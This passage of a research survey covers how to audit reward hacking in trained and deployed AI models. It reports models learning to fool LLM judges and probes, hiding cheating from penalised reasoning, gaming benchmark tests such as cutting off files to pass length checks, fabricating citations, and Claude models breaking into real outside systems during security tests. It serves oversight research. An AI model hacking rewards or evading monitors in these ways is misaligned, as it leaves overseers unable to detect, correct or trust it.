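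Wang and colleagues audited answers on which two reward models disagreed, a sign that something may be wrong. Li and colleagues chose groups by how strongly training would reinforce a hack there. Li and colleagues' rule is tied more directly to what the algorithm will do next, but it depends on counting clear passes and failures in each group, which graded scores don't allow.

Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time. An experiment with low-pass targeting and scaled random penalties at several starting hack rates would show how much each one contributes. It is also unclear why the projected correction succeeded on the digit task and failed in Countdown-Code, which used a different model, task and update method. Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness in the unbiased corrections reduces accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran each condition only three times,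 so they could easily have missed a real advantage from targeting.

### When the strong check has gaps

All these designs rely on the strong check. Li and colleagues assume that this check is reliable and that its mistakes don't depend on what the model does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses exact answers as the check. Wang and colleagues treat two reward models as the standard of quality, and the AI judges agreed with those models on about 86 percent of comparisons.

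If a strong check never detects one kind of hack, no audit rate or penalty will deter it. Penalizing other hacks can also increase its advantage. Suppose two of the sixteen answers in a LeetCode group are hacks and the rest fail. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of 2.63 before normalization. If the audit catches one and gives it a reward of −2.5, the group's average falls and the other hack's advantage rises to 3.0.

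Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model in the LeetCode setting against imperfect checks, which they applied to every answer instead of a sample. Some checks were realistic, such as a language model judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Others were artificial and gave the right verdict except for random errors.

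The artificial checks with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as realistic ones that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, which follow no pattern and only lower the average penalty. With the 90 percent check, a hack earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. A realistic check makes the same mistake repeatedly, and the model learns to exploit it during training, much as pollution rose on the days when nobody was measuring.

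Simple tricks fooled the judge. The share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 percent in unmonitored runs to 29 percent under the judge, and the share with labelled printouts of test cases rose from 5 to 21 percent. Wong and colleagues also gave answers from the first three runs to three judges that had not been used in the training. The original judge's accuracy had fallen by 43 percent, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 percent. Adding a second AI reviewer may therefore help less than one would expect from its separate training.

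Judges' accuracy before training poorly predicted how accurate they would stay once a model was training against them. Four judges performed about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. A developer choosing a strong check should therefore test it against a model that has had a chance to exploit it.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more often but created more pressure to evade the check. In the most extreme setup, 40 percent of runs ended with a model whose answers were almost all wrong. Dropping suspicious answers from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to evade a probe, but the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had never detected.

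Jiang and colleagues saw a text-based detector fail even more badly. Its score was how often it ranked a shortcut above an honest answer, and guessing would score 0.5. After 240 steps of training against the detector, its score had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46 percent of passing answers used shortcuts. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. A second detector, which read the model's internal activity and did not affect the reward, still flagged 96 percent of them.

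Detectors of that second type kept working well for up to 360 steps when Jiang and colleagues used them as the penalty. Wong and colleagues had less success with probes, possibly because they trained most of them on examples from other settings. A probe trained on hacks from the same setting did suppress hacking, although the model's internal activity still shifted in runs the probe was not trained on.

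Auditors may want to use the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer, because it can openly mention a plan to cheat. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effects of penalizing such reasoning during training. Wong and colleagues summarize the result: the penalty can fail to stop the cheating and instead lead the model to obscure its reasoning. Reasoning that looks clean is then no longer good evidence of honest work. Wong and colleagues also cite later research suggesting that penalizing only the final answer can have a similar effect.

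A model might learn to evade an imperfect strong check more slowly if the check is used on only a sample, since the model would get less feedback about the gaps. But in experiments by Wong and colleagues, when penalties were light and infrequent, the model learned to hack without needing to evade the check.

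## Auditing the outputs of deployed models at scale

A deployed model can write millions of outputs that nobody scores or reads. An AI judge can serve as the weak check on all of them, and people can serve as the strong check on perhaps a thousand. To combine the two, an auditor can have the judge sort the outputs into two piles and have people check a sample from each.

Suppose a model has written a million outputs. The auditor would:

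1. Define a bad output and close the log.
2. Have the AI judge screen every output. It flags 50,000.
3. Have people review 400 flagged outputs, chosen at random. They confirm that 60 percent are bad.
4. Have people review 600 unflagged outputs, also chosen at random. They find that six, or 1 percent, are bad.
5. Apply each rate to its own pile and add the results.

bad outputs = 50,000 × 0.60 + 950,000 × 0.01 = 30,000 + 9,500 = 39,500

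margin = 1.96 × √(50,000² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400 + 950,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 600) ≈ 7,900

The estimate is 39,500 bad outputs, plus or minus about 7,900 at 95 percent confidence. Reviewers shouldn't know whether an output was flagged, because that could sway them.

The unflagged pile contributes 91 percent of the variance because each bad output that reviewers find there stands for about 1,580 outputs, compared with 125 in the flagged pile. The six bad outputs found there are also too few for the bell curve to work well. An exact method gives a range of roughly 33,000 to 51,000 for the total, so the true number is more likely to be far above the estimate than far below it.

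Even a mediocre judge helps a lot. About 40 percent of this judge's flags are wrong, and it misses about a quarter of the bad outputs. Without it, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would have a margin of error of about 12,100, and people would have to read about 2,300 outputs to match the combined design's margin.

Moving about 200 reviews from the flagged outputs to the unflagged ones would reduce the margin only to 7,400. The margin would shrink more if the judge could pick out borderline cases. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged outputs are borderline and include 7,500 of the 9,500 bad outputs the judge missed. If reviewers read 200 of the borderline outputs and 400 of the other 900,000, the margin falls to about 5,400. But they would usually find at most one bad output among those 400, so the auditor should again use an exact method.

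### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues gave a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels, called *prediction-powered inference*. For an average, it works like this:

estimate = average judge score over all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge score) over the human sample

In the example, the judge scores a flagged output 1 and any other output 0, so its average is 5 percent. Human reviewers find that false flags raise this average by 2 percentage points and missed outputs lower it by 0.95. The corrected rate is 5 − 2 + 0.95 = 3.95 percent, the same as before. Because the auditor sampled flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates, the human corrections need inverse-probability weights.

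The judge can be biased without biasing the estimate, because the human sample measures the bias. But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If this judge flagged 100,000 outputs to catch the same 30,000, correcting its verdicts with a plain random sample of 1,000 would give a margin of about 17,100, worse than having no judge at all. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's scores a weight, λ:

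estimate = λ × average judge score + average of (human verdict − λ × judge score)

The auditor chooses λ, the weight given to the judge, to minimize the margin. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human sample.

| How the auditor uses 1,000 human reviews | Margin |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | 12,100 |
| Random sample, judge at full weight | 10,600 |
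| Random sample, judge at the best weight (0.59) | 9,100 |
| 400 flagged outputs and 600 unflagged | 7,900 |

The method treats the human verdicts as correct, so the auditor still has to adjust for reviewers' errors. The judge also has to stay fixed, because if engineers tune it on the same 1,000 human verdicts, it will agree with people more often on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

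### Looking at results before the audit ends

Auditors of a deployed model will want to check the results as they arrive, but repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate on all the data so far after each of five equal batches has about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With ten batches, the chance is 19 percent.

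*Sequential tests* let the auditor check the results repeatedly by keeping a running score. Suppose the auditor wants to show that less than 2 percent of the unflagged outputs are bad, and expects the rate to be 1 percent. The score starts at 1. Each clean output multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01, and each bad one by 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or one half. If the true rate is 2 percent or more, the score does not grow on average, and a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every output and stop when the score reaches 20.

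With 594 clean outputs and six bad ones, the score is only 6.5. Another 111 clean outputs would raise it to 20, but each bad one would add 68 to the number of clean outputs needed. If the true rate of bad outputs is 1 percent, the auditor will need about 960 reviews in total, on average, to reach 20.

Election officials use the same idea in *risk-limiting audits*, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. Suppose the count gives one of two candidates 55 percent of the vote. Officials draw paper ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each vote for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each vote for the loser. At a risk limit of 5 percent, they stop when the score reaches 20. If the reported count is right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, or about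 3,700 if the winner's reported share is 52 percent. If the score never reaches 20, officials count every ballot by hand.

Nobody can read a million model outputs by hand, so an auditor should announce some other fallback before the audit starts. For example, the developer might have to stop advertising an error rate below 2 percent until the evidence supports it. Election ballots are also more independent evidence than most model logs, because voters mark them and the candidates don't keep them.

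### Using one audit's evidence on other outputs

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor to check 4,487 solutions from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. In one task, a model had to produce a smaller compressed file, but the benchmark checked only the file's length. The model cut off the end of a valid file, which made it shorter but unreadable.

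For each solution, an AI agent turned the task description into a checklist, looked for requirements the solution might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the audited solution failed it. A second agent then checked that the task description required the behavior being tested. The audit rejected 34.4 percent of the passing solutions, which lowered the models' overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

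Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version on three of the benchmarks. They first wrote extra tests for each task, then audited up to three randomly chosen solutions per task and ran every confirmed test on all the task's other solutions. Unlike Medicare's extrapolation, this method rejects a solution only if it has failed a test that anyone can rerun. It works because solutions to the same task often share a defect. The cheaper version caught 72.4 percent of the solutions that the full audit rejected, at 15.4 percent of the cost. Writing extra tests without looking at any solutions caught only 13.4 percent.

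But the cheaper version rejected 1,863 solutions, while the full audit rejected 1,265 and agreed with only 49.2 percent of the cheaper version's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A test written for one solution can require something the description only implies, and the cheaper version uses that test to reject other solutions without a further check of the test itself. A developer whose score depended on these rejections would have good reason to object.

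The two-pile design could correct the count. An auditor could run the full audit on 100 random solutions that the cheaper version had rejected and 100 that it had passed, and so estimate the full audit's total of 1,265 to within about 200. At roughly $9 per solution, this would add about $1,800, whereas the full audit of all 2,931 solutions cost about $26,000.

The full audit also excuses common failures. If the task description only implies a requirement and most models skip it, Yao and colleagues blame the description and don't reject the solutions. They acknowledge that models may infer such a requirement and still skip it because tests have never rewarded meeting it. Comparing models only with each other can excuse whatever they all do, as with the marketplace insurers.

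### A judge that changed during the study

A judge can also get worse partway through an audit. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. An AI judge searched the web to check whether the works they cited existed. Naboulsi had publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

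The models included versions from before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent before post-training and 56.7 percent after. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models, while the untuned ones fabricated less. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without data on which works existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

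One would expect this if training had rewarded the appearance of scholarship. But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions where fabrication was most tempting, and that prediction was wrong. The models may instead have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

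The judge's searches became less reliable during the study. The judge sometimes failed to find real works and called them fabricated, so Naboulsi treats the rates from that period as upper bounds. For a model that consistently fabricates 20 percent of its citations, the reported rate would rise from 24 to 40 percent if the share of real works the judge failed to find rose from 5 to 25 percent.

Comparisons between models are more reliable if the judge's errors affect the models equally. At the same 25 percent failure rate, a second model with 40 percent fake citations would score 55 percent, so the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 15, but the models' ranking would stay the same. Naboulsi therefore tested whether the decline affected some experimental conditions more than others, and had the judge repeat some verdicts. One person labelled all the examples for the human check, so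 nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. Naboulsi cites a detector by Ren and colleagues that looks for invalid shortcuts in science answers and misses 39 percent of expert-confirmed cases, so its rates are lower bounds. An auditor can catch either problem by having people review a few flagged and unflagged outputs every week, instead of validating the judge only once at the start.

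### What a penalty means after deployment

A penalty falls on the developer or its customers. It usually doesn't change the deployed model, and it affects the next model only if the developer responds.

| Penalty | Who bears it | Whether it can change the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a flagged benchmark attempt zero | The developer, through a lower ranking | Only if the developer uses the score to train or choose models |
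| Discounting the whole score by the estimated hack rate | The developer, including for attempts nobody reviewed | Also through the developer, but undetected hacks no longer help as much |
| Retraining | The developer, in computing and staff time | Yes, directly, though the model may learn to evade the check |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer loses revenue and customers lose a tool | Only if the developer changes how it trains the replacement |
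| Charging the developer | The developer, and customers if prices rise | Only if the expected charge exceeds the cost of a fix |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, already uses the mildest of these. According to Naboulsi, in August 2026 it began giving zero to attempts on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, when it found reward hacking, such as looking up the reference solution online. The company doesn't publish hack rates, so readers can't tell how much this lowered each model's score.

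Li and colleagues treated caught hacks as ordinary failures in some training runs. When a caught hack scores zero in this way, a model loses nothing by trying one on a task it can't solve. With a detector that misses 39 percent of hacks, each hack would still earn 0.39 points on average. A caught hack would have to score below −0.64 for hacking to lower the model's average score on such tasks.

Discounting the whole score accounts for undetected hacks, but the discount has to be estimated from a sample of that model's own attempts. On DeepSWE, one of the benchmarks that Yao and colleagues audited, 43.5 percent of passing solutions failed the full audit. Suppose a model passes half its tasks and only 10 percent of those passes are bad. Its corrected score should be 45 percent, but the benchmark's average discount would cut it to 28 percent. Even a small sample of the model's own passes would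 be fairer. If reviewers read 100 of them and reject ten, a deliberately low estimate of the bad share is about 6 percent, which gives a score of 47 percent.

Charging the developer is closest to what Medicare does. Suppose a customer's contract provides a refund of $2 for each bad output. For the million outputs, the refund would be $79,000 at the middle estimate, or $68,600 at the one-sided 90 percent lower limit of about 34,300 bad outputs. If the model writes a million outputs a week and the customer audits every week, the developer expects to refund about $3.6 million a year based on the lower limit, and would willingly spend $500,000 on a fix. If the customer audits one week in ten, the expected refunds fall to about $357,000, less than the fix costs. Refunds also don't help people outside the contract, such as a patient who follows bad advice from a clinic's chatbot.

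Retraining is the only penalty in the table that changes a model directly. After retraining, the auditor needs a fresh sample, because the new model may have improved only on outputs like the audited ones.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

Outside auditors of AI companies often can't draw their own sample. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. It based this argument on eight claims, including that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities.

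*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

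Reviewers can judge whether a conclusion follows from selected evidence, and can give particular weight to examples that count against the company that supplied them. But they can't calculate a rate from it. If a report describes five cases that a monitor missed, those could be five out of ten or five out of 5,000. If Jurkovic and colleagues had been able to draw 300 transcripts at random from a closed log and found nothing wrong, they could have said with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the transcripts in the log had a problem they could recognize.

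METR had much more access for a second review, on whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

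Reviews like these can still improve what a developer reports about itself. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Shared blind spots

A judge built from a similar model may miss the same things as the model it checks. In the audits by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and was also one of the models audited. The reference solutions protected models from many unfair tests, but they couldn't reveal a defect that GPT-5.5 hadn't written a test for.

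As with Medicare's coders, a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the first example, the judge misses 9,500 bad outputs. An equally good second judge would miss only about 2,300 of those if its errors were independent, but all 9,500 if it made the same errors. The auditor can check whether the judges share errors by having people read a random sample of the outputs that both passed.

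The unflagged outputs matter most when a developer trains its next model against the same judge. Suppose the number of flags then falls from 50,000 to 25,000, with 60 percent still correct, while the share of unflagged outputs that are bad rises from 1 to 2.5 percent. The total number of bad outputs is 15,000 + 24,375, or about 39,400, which is almost unchanged, but someone watching only the flags would think it had halved.

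Sampling unflagged outputs won't find every blind spot either. A failure that affects one unflagged output in a thousand would occur 950 times among them, but a sample of 600 would miss it completely 55 percent of the time. A larger sample would be more likely to catch it, but only if reviewers can recognize the failure when they read it.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures matter even if they happen only once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

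Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered another set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident there. The first search had worked from an incomplete list, so reading the listed transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident.

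Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Random sampling would have been an impractical way to find the four incidents. If each occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have had to read about 254 million transcripts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Running a filter that takes little compute on every transcript, then examining what it flags more closely, is a much better way to search for such failures.

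That search is weaker evidence that no other incidents occurred. It found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, even if the four were a random selection. The filter also looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a serious failure of another kind. In addition, Claude was reviewing other Claude models' conduct. People could check a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter did not flag, but if they read 3,000 and found nothing, as many as 472,000 bad ones could remain.

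Developers can also try to provoke rare failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model, alongside fixed tests and monitoring of training and deployment. Provoking a failure shows that it is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use, because the tester chose the conditions.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an attempt to estimate such probabilities without observing any failures. The Alignment Research Center, where Winer works, wants to study the structure a model acquires during training and use it to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. Winer calls this a "hoped-for pipeline", and several of its parts are still open research problems.
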